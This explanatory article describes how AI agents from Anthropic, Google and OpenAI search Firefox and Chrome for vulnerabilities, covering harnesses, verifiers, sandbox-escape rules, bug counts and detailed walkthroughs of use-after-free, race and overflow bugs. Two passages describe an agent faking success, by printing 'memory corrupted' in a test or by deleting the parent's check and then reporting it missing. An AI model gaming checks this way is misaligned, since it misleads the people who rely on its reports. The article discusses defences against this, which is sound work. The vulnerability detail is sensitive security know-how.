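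Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a page of advice for AI agents that audit Chrome's code, has stricter and more detailed rules. To show memory corruption in a renderer, the agent needs one of a few results, such as an AddressSanitizer report of a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds access. For V8, a failed debug assertion also counts. A debug assertion is a condition that developers expect always to hold and that only debug builds check. Many of these failures are security bugs, and Chrome's developers treat them all as such until they know otherwise.

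The page also lists results that never count, such as a browser running out of memory, a use-after-free that MiraclePtr protects against, or a read within 32 kilobytes of address zero, where programs usually crash harmlessly. It forbids agents to use log messages as evidence, because an agent could write a test case that prints "memory corrupted" without corrupting anything. Jasika Bawa of Chrome's security team announced the page in April 2026. Bawa (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that outside researchers can add it to their agents' instructions to make relevant findings more likely.

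### Bugs that do not crash

AddressSanitizer is a good verifier because misusing memory is wrong in any program. No such general test exists for logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow but does not misuse memory. In one report Mozilla published, a compromised content process could send any image as wallpaper, and the parent process would decode it. Decoding an image is normal behaviour, but here the parent did this risky work on data from a process it should not have trusted. Mozilla noted that the reasoning needed to identify such a bug is hard to automate.

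Developers can write a specific test for some rules, such as the rule that a page from one site must not read private data from another. Chromium accepts proof that a page on evil.com learned text that good.com shows only to a logged-in user. A program can check for this by planting a secret on one test site and looking for it on the other. Each rule needs its own test, and someone has to think of the rule first. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that the simplest of four tested ways of using language models on bugs that break such rules worked best.

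### Choosing where to look

Firefox has tens of thousands of source files, too many to run a long search on each one. In a cheaper first step, a model reads the files and scores them. Mozilla asks it to score how likely each file is to contain a memory-safety bug and how easily a web page can reach the file's code. A file is a poor target if it is complicated but no page can reach it, or if every page uses it but it is simple. The file that implements the document ranks near the top because it is large and directly exposed to pages.

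Mozilla scores C++ files and two kinds of definition file. IPDL files define the messages that Firefox's processes may send each other, and Web IDL files define the functions that pages may call. Both kinds show where untrusted data enters. Mozilla then adjusts the ranking using other information, such as how thoroughly earlier runs explored a file and whether they kept finding bugs Mozilla already knew about.

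Carlini and colleagues score files on a single scale from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. They start with the highest-scoring files and work down, so a file with a low score comes later but isn't necessarily excluded.

Giving each agent a different file also makes the results more varied. If a thousand agents were all asked to find a bug anywhere in Firefox, many of them would look in the same obvious places and return the same bug. Each agent starts from its target file but can read the whole source tree and follow calls into other files, as the agent in the slideshow example did when it looked up the caller of `showSlide`. Without this access, it could hardly find bugs that depend on several distant parts of the browser.

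### Mozilla's pipeline

Mozilla could reuse most of this machinery from its fuzzing team, which already had a system for running strange web pages and recording what broke. Mozilla (2021) describes the system's parts. One program downloads the right build of Firefox, since each sanitizer and operating system needs a different one. Another, Grizzly, opens test cases in the browser and watches for crashes and hangs. A third, FuzzManager, groups similar crashes so developers do not receive the same bug hundreds of times. Other tools shorten long test cases and search Firefox's history for the change that introduced a bug.

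The agents' tools reuse parts of this fuzzing infrastructure. One tool opens test pages through Grizzly, and its list of crashes to ignore is in FuzzManager's format. The rest of the system handles a page written by a model much as it handles one generated by a fuzzer.

Mozilla's engineers began with small experiments in early 2026, after fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent them. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes, watched it work in a terminal, and adjusted the prompts and the surrounding code. Once that worked well, they ran many copies of the model at once on temporary virtual machines, which are simulated computers that exist only for the length of a job. Each machine received one target file and wrote its findings to shared storage. A copy may edit and rebuild Firefox during its search, but those edits are deleted with the machine, so they cannot affect another copy's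 results.

Handling a large number of findings takes further work. Two agents with different target files can find the same bug. In the slideshow example, the agents assigned to the files containing `removeSlideAt` and `nextSlide` might write the same test page. Mozilla therefore compares new findings with known issues, and its published tools let an agent search Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, and read the comments on earlier reports. For each new bug, somebody must judge how severe it is, find the right developer, and track the bug until a fix ships. Other agents draft some of the fixes, but Mozilla's developers review them as they would any other change.

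According to Mozilla, other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but the pipeline around it depends on a project's own code, tools and habits. Mozilla revised its pipeline many times, working with the Firefox engineers who were receiving the bugs. The pipeline made it easy to change models later, so when Mozilla got access to Claude Mythos Preview, it could replace the earlier model and leave the rest as it was.

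### The rule for sandbox escapes

A sandbox escape needs a different kind of test because the attack starts from a content process that the attacker already controls. An ordinary web page cannot trigger such a bug, since the content process's own code would stop the page from sending the harmful message.

Suppose a page can save a note of up to 100 characters. The content process checks the length and sends the note to the parent process, which copies it into a space for 100 characters without checking again. As long as the content process works properly, no page can exploit the missing check. But an attacker who has taken over the content process can skip its check and send a longer note, and the parent will write past the end of the space.

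Mozilla lets the model reproduce this situation by changing Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only in the content process. In the example, the model would remove the length check there, rebuild Firefox, and save a long note. If AddressSanitizer then reports an out-of-bounds write in the parent, the parent has a real bug. If the parent checks the length itself, it rejects the note and the test fails.

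This fairly simulates a compromised process because an attacker who runs machine code in a content process can already ignore any check in it and send any message the process can send. Changing the parent process would give the model an ability that such an attacker lacks. The model could delete the parent's length check and then report that the check was missing, which is the kind of faked success that Mozilla's second agent looks for. Some code runs in both processes, so the model has to make sure that its changes to that code take effect only in the content process.

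The rule leaves out the first half of the exploit chain because it starts from an attacker who already has a bug that compromises the content process.

Human researchers work under the same assumption. Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape, and a report qualifies even if it assumes that the attacker already runs code in the content process. The program has a similar rule for RLBox, which confines third-party libraries inside Firefox. A researcher may add a memory-safety bug to one of those libraries and then try to escape RLBox. In both cases, the researcher may compromise the part that the defence assumes an attacker might control, but may not change the defence itself.

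For Chrome, Chromium recommends first trying MojoJS, a test feature that lets JavaScript on a test page send messages that normally only the renderer's C++ code can send. This is simpler because the agent doesn't have to rebuild anything. If MojoJS doesn't work, the agent may submit a source code change, which must affect only code that runs in the renderer.

This rule lets models search an area that fuzzers cover poorly. A fuzzer can send the parent process random messages, but many of these bugs need several valid messages in a particular order or at a particular moment. Mozilla had some success there with new fuzzing techniques, but found that the models covered the area much more thoroughly.

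### Chrome's harness

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a harness that Chrome's security team built around Google's Gemini model in early 2026. The team had worked with Project Zero on earlier systems, including Naptime, but wanted to search more of Chrome with fewer false positives.

Unlike Mozilla's agents, Google's analyse source code without running it, according to Google. They work on locked-down machines with no general internet access, and they cannot change the system or open files outside certain source directories. This makes them safer to operate, but they don't get immediate feedback from a sanitizer build. Testing happens later, during triage, when an automated system looks for a proof of concept in each report and runs it on the affected versions of Chrome.

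An agent that only reads code can report a bug without producing a crash. One early finding was a flaw that let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files. A sanitizer would not normally flag a browser for reading a file. But something else must then filter out the wrong reports, and Chrome uses a second agent called the critic for this.

The critic works in a separate context, without the text the first agent built up during its search. An agent that has spent a long time developing a theory may repeat its own mistaken assumption when asked to check it, whereas the critic starts fresh and judges the theory by the report. Unlike AddressSanitizer, though, the critic is a language model, so it can accept a bad argument or reject a good one.

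To judge a report, the critic needs to know what each part of Chrome should protect and whom it may trust. Google encourages developers to write this down in files named SECURITY.md, stored beside the code. For example, Chrome DevTools, the browser's built-in tools for web developers, has a console where a developer can type and run any code. Without further explanation, an agent could mistake this for a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code to run. According to the DevTools file, the console is meant to do this, and tricking a developer into pasting hostile code there is outside the threat model, the list of attacks that the software should resist. The threat model does include a page taking over the DevTools process or stealing local files unrelated to the debugging.

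A SECURITY.md file can also cause mistakes. If a developer mistakenly wrote that some data always comes from a trusted source, the critic might dismiss a correct report that the data can come from an untrusted one. The files record what developers believe about their code, and false beliefs about code are a common cause of bugs.

Google also built a knowledge base containing all of Chrome's past CVEs and the complete history of its code. A model's training data stops at some date and covers only part of any project's history. With the knowledge base, an agent can see when and why a developer added a line, or how somebody fixed a similar bug elsewhere. Past bugs had already proved useful as starting points. Project Zero (2024) argued that a known bug gives a model a concrete theory, that the code probably contains another one like it, whereas a request to find any vulnerability is much vaguer.

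Finally, the harness scans the same code several times, because a model may take a different path on each run. If one scan has a 30% chance of finding a particular bug, and the scans are independent, then the chance that at least one of five scans finds it is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If each scan has probability p of finding a bug, n scans find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Repeating scans helps little with a bug that the model almost never notices. If p is 0.1%, five scans raise the chance only to about 0.5%. A different model may be much more likely to find that bug, which is one reason to use several. Google's harness accepts both proprietary models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Google also repeats its scans as models improve.

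### Scanning files and scanning changes

A search can start from a file, which may be decades old, or from a change that a developer has just made. In the spring of 2026, Mozilla scanned mostly by file and function. It planned to add scans of each new change, which it expected to work at least as well as file scans.

A code change is a good starting point because it is usually short and comes with a description of what the developer meant to do. If the scan finds a bug before the change reaches users, the developer can fix it while they still remember the code, and attackers never get a released version to exploit. Scanning a day's changes also costs less than rescanning tens of millions of lines. Google writes that bulk scanning can't keep up with how fast Chrome's code changes.

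Google therefore has models scan code changes as part of the systems that test new code and decide whether to accept it. Every 24 hours, it also runs the bug-finding agent Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, over all of Chrome's changes. In May 2026, these tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Big Sleep is also part of V8's routine testing, and *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares it there with Google's main JavaScript fuzzer.

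A scanner that read only the changed lines would miss many browser bugs, because a change in one file can make older code in another unsafe, as with the panel. Suppose line 3 of `nextSlide` called a function that ran no page script until a developer added a script event to it. That change would not touch the file containing `nextSlide`. To find the bug, the model has to find every caller of the changed function and check whether each one is still safe if a script runs at that point. Google describes this kind of bug as a major challenge in large projects, and uses models in its acceptance system partly because traditional static analysis misses such interactions.

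Scanning changes also misses bugs already in the code, such as the 15-year-old one in `<legend>`. Finding those requires file scans, which need to be repeated because next year's model may recognise a bug in a change that this year's model approved, and by then the change will be old code.

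## What did the models find in Firefox?

In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla's engineers then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in a single April release they fixed 271 of the bugs it found. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more, all of high severity. These totals count different things, so they can't be used to rank the models.

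### Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6's success at reproducing old Firefox CVEs surprised Ben Asher and colleagues, because each one had taken people significant effort to uncover. But they could not tell how much of that success came from the model's training data. Mozilla keeps reports of security bugs private at first, then opens them after most users have received the fix (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Anyone can then read the description and the developers' discussion, and see which lines changed in the corrected source code. A model trained on internet text may have seen all of this. If it remembered even vaguely that a certain function once had a use-after-free, it could skip most of the search.

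Searching the current version of Firefox for unreported bugs avoided this problem, though the model may still have learned from similar bugs elsewhere. Human researchers also learn from past bugs, and much of their skill is recognising a familiar mistake in unfamiliar code.

Twenty minutes into the search for new bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and then two colleagues confirmed it too. They filed it in Bugzilla with a description and a proposed fix, which Claude had written and the team had checked. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the program.

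The researchers could not check crashes as fast as the model produced them. A Mozilla researcher who had contacted them encouraged them to send all the crashes in bulk, including any that were unchecked or might be unrelated to security. The researchers also widened the search from the JavaScript engine to other parts of the browser. By the end, they had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 separate reports.

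Mozilla issued CVEs for 22 of the bugs. A reposted news story, anti abuse's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Helps Uncover 22 Firefox Flaws*, reports that 14 were rated high, 7 moderate and 1 low. It dates the search to January 2026. A chart by Anthropic instead places the 22 vulnerabilities in February, when Mozilla says it received Anthropic's first reports. Firefox 148, released in late February, fixed most of what the team had reported.

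The other 90 reports covered non-security bugs. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes them as crashes and logic errors. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* adds that some of the less serious findings were assertion failures of a kind that fuzzers also find. Some of the logic errors, however, belonged to classes that fuzzers had not found before. Mozilla had fixed most of the 90 by the time it announced the work.

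About 20% of the reports therefore led to a CVE, but this percentage does not measure the method's accuracy. Mozilla had asked for the whole batch without a filter for security relevance, and the researchers could have raised the percentage by sending fewer reports.

Two weeks of searching with Opus 4.6 produced 22 vulnerabilities. That is more than the number reported from all sources combined in any month of 2025, according to Anthropic's chart, but Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 security fixes a month that year. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic counted CVEs and Mozilla counted individual bugs, many of which share a CVE. By Mozilla's count, the search found about as many security bugs as Mozilla normally fixed in a month. That is a lot for one outside team, though far fewer than were found later.

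### Claude Mythos Preview

Mozilla's pipeline had found several serious bugs with publicly available models before Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's April announcement, which attributes the 271 bugs to an "initial evaluation" of an early version of the model. Mozilla's longer technical account doesn't give the length or cost of that evaluation, so readers can't calculate a rate of discovery from the 271 bugs.

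Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. A moderate bug would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps. Low bugs are nuisances, such as a safe crash, that are far from harming the user.

Mozilla also has a critical rating, which it reserves for bugs that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. It makes no technical distinction between critical and high, so the absence of critical bugs among the 271 is not evidence of how much damage they could have done.

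Mozilla rated 66% of the Mythos Preview bugs and 64% of the Opus 4.6 bugs as high severity, so the share of serious bugs did not fall even though Mythos Preview found many more. Those ratings depend partly on symptoms, because Mozilla rates most use-after-frees and out-of-bounds accesses found by AddressSanitizer as high severity without trying to build an exploit. Two searches that both rely on AddressSanitizer might have similar shares of high-severity bugs for that reason alone.

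The 271 bugs were among the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in its April 2026 releases. Mozilla published a breakdown of the 423 by source, but it split 111 of them only "roughly in third", so three of the figures below are approximate.

| How the bug came to Mozilla's attention | Security bugs fixed in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Mozilla's pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
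| Mozilla's pipeline with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Mozilla's pipeline with other models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and Mozilla's other techniques | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mozilla's pipeline accounted for about 345 of the fixes, or 82%. The remaining 78 or so are more than double the total for a typical month of 2025. Mozilla reported a significant rise in outside reports over the preceding months and noted that other projects had seen the same. Some of those outside researchers were probably using language models too, but Mozilla did not break down the 41 outside reports by method, so the share that models found could be higher than 82%.

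April's total also makes the rise look more sudden than it was. Mozilla counted bugs in the month when it shipped their fixes, and Firefox 150 shipped fixes in one day for bugs found over a longer period. The average for February through April is a better guide to how fast Mozilla and everyone reporting to it were finding bugs. February and March had 60 to 70 fixes each, which brings the three-month total to between 543 and 563 security bugs, or a little over 180 a month. That is six to nine times the 2025 rate, compared with 14 to 21 times for April alone.

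More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and others triaged reports, tested fixes and managed the releases. A monthly count of fixes depends on how many bugs Mozilla's staff can handle as well as how many the models find.

### Counts after April

Mozilla's monthly chart ends in April 2026. Later figures come from security advisories, which list CVEs for each release. These figures do not continue the chart's series.

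Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026), a bulletin on the Firefox update of 16 June, lists 42 vulnerabilities. April's Firefox 150 advisory had more than 40 CVEs, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*. Only three of them credited Claude, and three others covered 316 bugs in total. Some of the June entries could also cover many bugs, so the count of 42 doesn't show that the number of bugs fell sharply after April.

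Braun and Kerschbaumer, who both work on Firefox security, wrote in November that Mozilla had started publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. They said the reason was a possible change to the rules for assigning CVEs.

Firefox 159, released on 27 October, shows the effect of the new method. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that it included 167 security patches. *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (Security NEXT, 2026), from a Japanese news site, gave the ratings as 108 high, 52 moderate and 7 low, with none critical. Most of the vulnerabilities were memory errors such as buffer overflows and use-after-frees, according to *Релиз Firefox 159* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian report on the release.

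Under the old method, Firefox 159 would probably have had far fewer CVEs. Under the new one, Firefox 150 would have had more than 350, since each of its 316 grouped bugs would have had its own. Even with that correction, the two releases can't be compared fairly. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September, and Firefox 159 came out on a two-week schedule, so it had less time to accumulate fixes.

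The advisories are still evidence that Mozilla was fixing large numbers of serious bugs six months after the Mythos Preview release. Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that Mozilla continued to use frontier models to find and fix them. By then, other companies' models were also contributing. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) attributes all 167 fixes to OpenAI's tools in its headline, but only dozens of them in the article.

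### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI announced a model for security work in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November 2026. The company says the model is for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes, and that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) calls it a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model. At first, OpenAI offered it only to a select group of approved customers.

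Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. OpenAI gave Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and proposed patches, and Mozilla began adding fixes shortly after receiving the reports.

As EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) points out, Mozilla's "high" rating describes the bugs. None of the 81 bugs was critical on Mozilla's scale. OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which is easy to mistake for a bug rating, describes the model's hacking abilities on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities.

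GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 issues Mozilla already knew about were more severe than the original reports had suggested. For example, a developer might have filed a crash as harmless because the browser seems to stop safely. If a model then finds a page on which the same mistake writes to freed memory, Mozilla has reason to raise the rating and fix the bug sooner. This could matter as much as a new discovery when there are many known bugs and a limited number of engineers to fix them. The 30 issues are not new bugs, however, so they should not be added to the 81 discoveries.

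It is unclear how many of the 81 fixes were in Firefox 159. According to Bot Mutiny, the news site Crypto Briefing reported that Mozilla's advisory for the release credits OpenAI, which is consistent with TecStudio's "dozens". If all 81 were in that release, they would make up three-quarters of its 108 high-severity fixes. But Mozilla may equally have spread them over several releases, since it started fixing the bugs soon after receiving the reports and was publishing a new version every two weeks.

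### Comparing the three totals

The number of high-severity bugs is the best figure to compare, because it is available for all three efforts and Mozilla assigned the ratings each time.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who searched | Anthropic | Mozilla | OpenAI |
| Announced | March 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
| What the total counts | Bugs that received CVEs | Bugs fixed in Firefox 150 | High-severity bugs only |
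| Total | 22 | 271 | 81 |
| High severity | 14 | 180 | 81 |

Comparing Mythos Preview's 271 bugs with GPT-6 Cyber's 81 would overstate the difference, because OpenAI's total leaves out bugs rated moderate or low. If GPT-6 Cyber's findings had the same mix of ratings as the other two efforts, it would have found about 125 security bugs in all. That is a guess, since OpenAI may have looked specifically for serious bugs.

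Together, the three searches with language models found 275 high-severity bugs in Firefox. The counts can be added because each team was counting bugs that Mozilla had not known about. In 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month across all severity levels, or 240 to 360 for the year. The three searches therefore found about as many high-severity bugs as the total number of security bugs Mozilla fixed that year. This comparison does not depend on which model is better, and it excludes bugs that Mozilla found with other models or fixed in other releases.

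These results are not enough to rank the models, because the teams had different advantages and did different amounts of searching. Mozilla's engineers know the code, could revise their pipeline along with the developers who received the bugs, and could direct agents toward files where earlier runs had done well. Anthropic worked from outside, though Mozilla helped after receiving the first reports. A larger budget lets the same model make more attempts and so find more bugs. Anthropic searched for two weeks, while EconoTimes's report on GPT-6 Cyber gives no search time, cost or number of files.

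The starting code may matter most, because every search removes bugs that the next one could have found. This can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a browser has 100 bugs. Model A can find 60 of them. Model B is better and can find 80, including 55 of A's 60.

| Order of the searches | Found by A | Found by B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| B first, then A | 5 | 80 | 85 |

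If A searches first and developers fix what it finds, only 25 of the bugs B can find remain, so B finds less than half as many as A despite being the better model. GPT-6 Cyber was in B's position because it searched Firefox after Mozilla had spent months running Mythos Preview and other models over the code. It also had some new code to search, because developers had kept changing Firefox during that time. OpenAI's published figures do not separate old bugs from recent ones, so the size of either effect is unknown.

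Mythos Preview found its 271 bugs after Opus 4.6 had searched nearly 6,000 files for Anthropic and many more targets for Mozilla. The earlier searches had therefore left at least 271 security bugs undiscovered, minus any that developers introduced later. Opus 4.6 might have found some of them with more time. A search may stop finding bugs because it has reached the limit of its model or budget, even though many bugs remain.

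Mozilla's pipeline comes closest to a direct comparison of models, because its engineers could change the model and keep the rest. They reported that better models improved the whole system, making it better at finding possible bugs, writing test cases that demonstrate them, and explaining their causes and effects. April's fixes included about 308 bugs from Mythos Preview and about 37 from the pipeline's other models. The size of that gap suggests a real difference in ability, particularly since the people and tools were the same.

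It is still not a controlled test. Mozilla did not publish how much computing time each model received, and it had reason to give most of it to the newest one. The other models had also been used in February and March, and Mozilla had already fixed some of the bugs they found. A fair test would give each model its own copy of the same Firefox version, the same harness and the same budget, and would repeat the runs to see how much the totals vary by chance.

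## What do the Firefox bugs look like, and why had they survived?

In May 2026 Mozilla published twelve of the bug reports behind its recent fixes, sooner than it normally would. Mozilla tried to choose bugs from different parts of the browser but called the selection "somewhat arbitrary". It also wanted to show how deep and varied the findings were, so it probably favoured striking bugs over dull ones. Twelve is about 2% of the number of security bugs Mozilla fixed from February to April. The reports are therefore good examples of what the models could find, but weak evidence of how common each type of bug was.

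| Part of Firefox | Error | Process affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSLT, a language for transforming documents | Use-after-free | Content |
| `<object>` element | Use-after-free | Content |
| Colour picker | Use-after-free | Content |
| IndexedDB, a database for web pages | Use-after-free from a race condition | Parent |
| WebTransport, a type of network connection | Use-after-free from a race condition | Parent |
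| `<legend>` element | Not named in Mozilla's summary | Content |
| HTML tables | Integer overflow | Content |
| WebAssembly compiler | Uninitialised memory | Content |
| Messages carrying JavaScript values | Type confusion | Parent |
| DNS replies | Out-of-bounds read | Parent |
| RLBox | Gap in the checks on returned values | Whichever uses the library |
| Wallpaper images | Misplaced trust | Parent |

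Mozilla's summaries describe four of the twelve bugs as use-after-frees. The XSLT bug is a fifth, since it also fits the definition. The `<legend>` bug may be a sixth, because it involves the cycle collector, which frees objects.

Not all of these bugs had survived for long. The XSLT bug was 20 years old and the `<legend>` bug was 15, but the WebAssembly bug was only about a year old when it was found, and the type confusion was only a few months old.

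### A pointer into a table that moved

XSLT turns an XML document into another document, such as a web page. An XSLT program can define a key, which works like the index of a book. The `key()` function takes a value and returns the matching parts of the document. Firefox implements this with a hash table, which stores entries in an array and calculates each entry's position from its name.

When the array fills up, the program allocates a larger one, moves the entries across, and frees the old array. Programmers call this rehashing. Any pointer to an entry in the old array is then dangling. This invented function has the same kind of error:

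```
findMatches(value):
1    entry = table.findOrAdd(value)       // plain pointer into the array
2    matches = search(document, value)    // may call findMatches again
3    entry.matches = matches              // writes through the pointer
```

Suppose the array has room for four entries and already holds three. The outer call adds the fourth on line 1. Line 2 then calls the function again for another value. That value needs a fifth entry, so the table moves to a larger array and frees the old one. The inner call finishes correctly, but the outer call then writes into freed memory on line 3.

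This is re-entry, as in the panel example, but here the browser's function indirectly calls itself. Making the pointer strong would not help, because the entries are elements of one array and have no reference counts of their own. The function has to look up the entry again after line 2.

The error is harmless as long as the array has room, so a test that nests two calls will pass unless the inner call fills the table. That may be one reason fuzzers missed the real bug, though Mozilla doesn't explain why in its summary.

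An old crash report, Mozilla's *Crash [@ xul.dll!nsDependentCSubstring::nsDependentCSubstring]*, suggests another possible reason. A tester found that an XSLT program using `key()` could quickly exhaust the stack and crash Firefox. The fuzzer kept hitting this crash, so the tester stopped it from using `key()` until the crash was fixed about six years later, in Firefox 43. During that time, this fuzzer could not have found the `key()` bug.

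The older bug also survived the decade after Firefox 43, when people were finding other bugs in the same component. While Firefox 52 was in development, Mozilla received a report of a different use-after-free involving `key()`. Mozilla fixed another XSLT use-after-free, found by an outside researcher, in Firefox 135, and an out-of-bounds access in XSLT's sorting code in Firefox 136.

In a similar bug from early 2026, which is not one of the twelve, Firefox's layout code kept a reference to a hash table entry while calling a function that could change the table. A developer wrote in Mozilla's report that the reviewers had been aware of this danger but missed it, "I guess because the code structure unintentionally hides it". The same explanation could apply to the XSLT bug, but that is an inference.

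### Page code that runs too early

The `<object>` element embeds one document in another. It can contain fallback content for the browser to show if the embedding fails, and that content can include another `<object>`. The bug involved two `<object>` elements nested this way.

Firefox has a general defence against re-entry. While Firefox changes the DOM, a script blocker delays any task that could run the page's code until the change is complete. But when a script sets an attribute to the value it already has, Firefox has nothing to change and takes a shorter path through the code. According to Mozilla's report on this bug, that path had no script blocker.

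As a result, the outer element could start reloading its fallback content immediately. The function that did this held only a plain pointer to the inner element. Reloading the inner element discards the document inside it, which fires a `pagehide` event in that document. The page's handler for that event could remove the inner element while Firefox was still using it, bringing the element's reference count to zero.

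Firefox leaves such an element for a cleanup task that runs when the browser is idle, instead of freeing it immediately. The bug therefore also depends on the event loop, in which a browser process takes tasks from a queue and runs them one at a time. Sometimes code in the middle of one task has to wait for something and starts a nested event loop, which runs other tasks in the meantime. If the cleanup task runs then, it frees the inner element. When the original function resumes, it writes to one of the freed element's fields.

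The model's test case made the cleanup run at the right moment by calling a function that exists only in fuzzing builds. It therefore proved that the element's lifetime was wrong, but did not show how reliably an ordinary page could trigger the use-after-free. A commenter on the report pointed out that ordinary page code was enough to bring the count to zero too early, and Mozilla treated the bug as high severity.

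The report proposed that Firefox use a script blocker on the shorter path, hold strong pointers to the elements it is reloading, and clear the field before running the page's code instead of afterwards. The code for these steps is split between two source files, so a reviewer reading only one would see only part of the problem.

Mozilla's compile-time checker looks for objects that nothing keeps alive while script runs, but it cannot follow a call through a stored function address. Firefox stores the tasks that a script blocker would delay, and two such tasks lie on the path to this bug, which may be why the checker did not report it. Developers had also moved the faulty loop without noticing the error. Firefox 115, a 2023 version that Mozilla still supported, had an equivalent loop in a different function, and an engineer reproduced a crash there too.

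Mozilla describes the test case as intricate, and a long chain of conditions is a plausible reason for fuzzers to miss a bug. Suppose that five unusual conditions must occur together and that each appears independently in 1 of every 50 generated pages. The chance that a page meets all five is

(1/50)⁵ = 1 in 312,500,000.

These numbers are invented, and real fuzzers improve their odds by altering pages that reached new code. That helps less when the fuzzer has already reached the code for each condition separately, since only the combination is new. A model that has read the code can deliberately write a page that meets all five conditions.

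The colour picker bug also involved a nested event loop. It let the browser free a callback, a function stored to be called later, while that callback was still running. The user has to choose a colour in a dialog to trigger the bug. The model changed Firefox's source code to simulate that choice, which Mozilla says its tests could not otherwise automate. A fuzzer that only generates web pages could open the dialog but not choose a colour, which is probably why this bug went unnoticed.

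Mozilla emphasises that the `<legend>` bug involves widely separated pieces of code. A developer working on form captions would have little reason to think about the cycle collector or the limit on nested function calls.

### One list and two threads

Two of the twelve bugs are reference-count races in the parent process, and both are sandbox escapes. Mozilla's report on the WebTransport bug explains its cause in detail.

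WebTransport lets a page exchange data with a server. The page can supply a list of certificate fingerprints, short values that identify the server certificates it will accept. The parent process stores this list, and its main thread copies it while setting up the connection. If the content process sends a message to close the connection, a separate thread that handles network traffic empties the list.

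A list with two fingerprints, A and B, is enough to show how the reference counts go wrong:

| Moment | Count for A | Count for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list holds both fingerprints | 1 | 1 |
| The main thread copies A | 2 | 1 |
| The network thread empties the list | 1 | 0, so the program frees B |
| The main thread tries to copy B | 1 | Use-after-free |

The list held only strong pointers, but a strong pointer cannot protect an object that another thread frees before the pointer is copied. Programs usually prevent this with a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. The code that emptied the list took the lock, but the code that copied the list did not, so the two could run at once.

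Firefox's developers had marked the neighbouring fields as protected by the lock, which lets the compiler warn about code that uses them without holding the lock, but they had not marked this list. They had also written a debug assertion that the closing code would run on the main thread. The assertion was false when a closing message arrived early in setup, but release builds do not check debug assertions.

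The engineer who fixed the bug wrote that only a compromised content process could send the closing message so early. Ordinary tests use a content process that follows the rules, so they probably never made the assertion fail. Timing also made the bug hard to trigger. With only a few fingerprints, the copying finishes almost instantly. The model's test case used 10,000, which kept the main thread busy for about a millisecond, and the bug then appeared within one or two attempts.

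Mozilla makes the general point that fuzzers cover sandbox escapes poorly, and this applies to both race conditions. The role of messages and timing in the WebTransport bug, however, is an inference from the report.

The other race was in IndexedDB. According to Mozilla's summary, it let a compromised content process manipulate reference counts in the parent process. Reference-count bugs in IndexedDB do not always depend on timing. In a related report outside the twelve, Mozilla described a parent-process function that released a file record and then used it again on the same thread. Someone reading that function could, in principle, see the whole error without considering other threads.

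### More than 65,535 rows

The table bug doesn't require unusual timing or a long chain of events. In HTML, a cell with `rowspan="3"` covers three rows. The HTML standard limits this attribute to 65,534, according to the bug tracker for WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Zero is a special case, and a cell with `rowspan="0"` covers all the remaining rows in its part of the table, however many there are.

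For each position that such a cell covers, Firefox stores the distance back to the row where the cell starts. In Debian's copy of *celldata.h* from the Firefox 149 source, this distance is a 16-bit field. This is probably the field that overflowed, since it matches Mozilla's description of the bug.

Sixteen bits can represent 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different values, from 0 to 65,535. The code that stores a distance does not check that it fits, and the code that reads it back keeps only 16 bits. For a true distance d, the result is

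distance read back = d mod 65,536,

which is the remainder after dividing d by 65,536.

| True distance | In binary | Distance read back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65,534 | 1111111111111110 | 65,534 |
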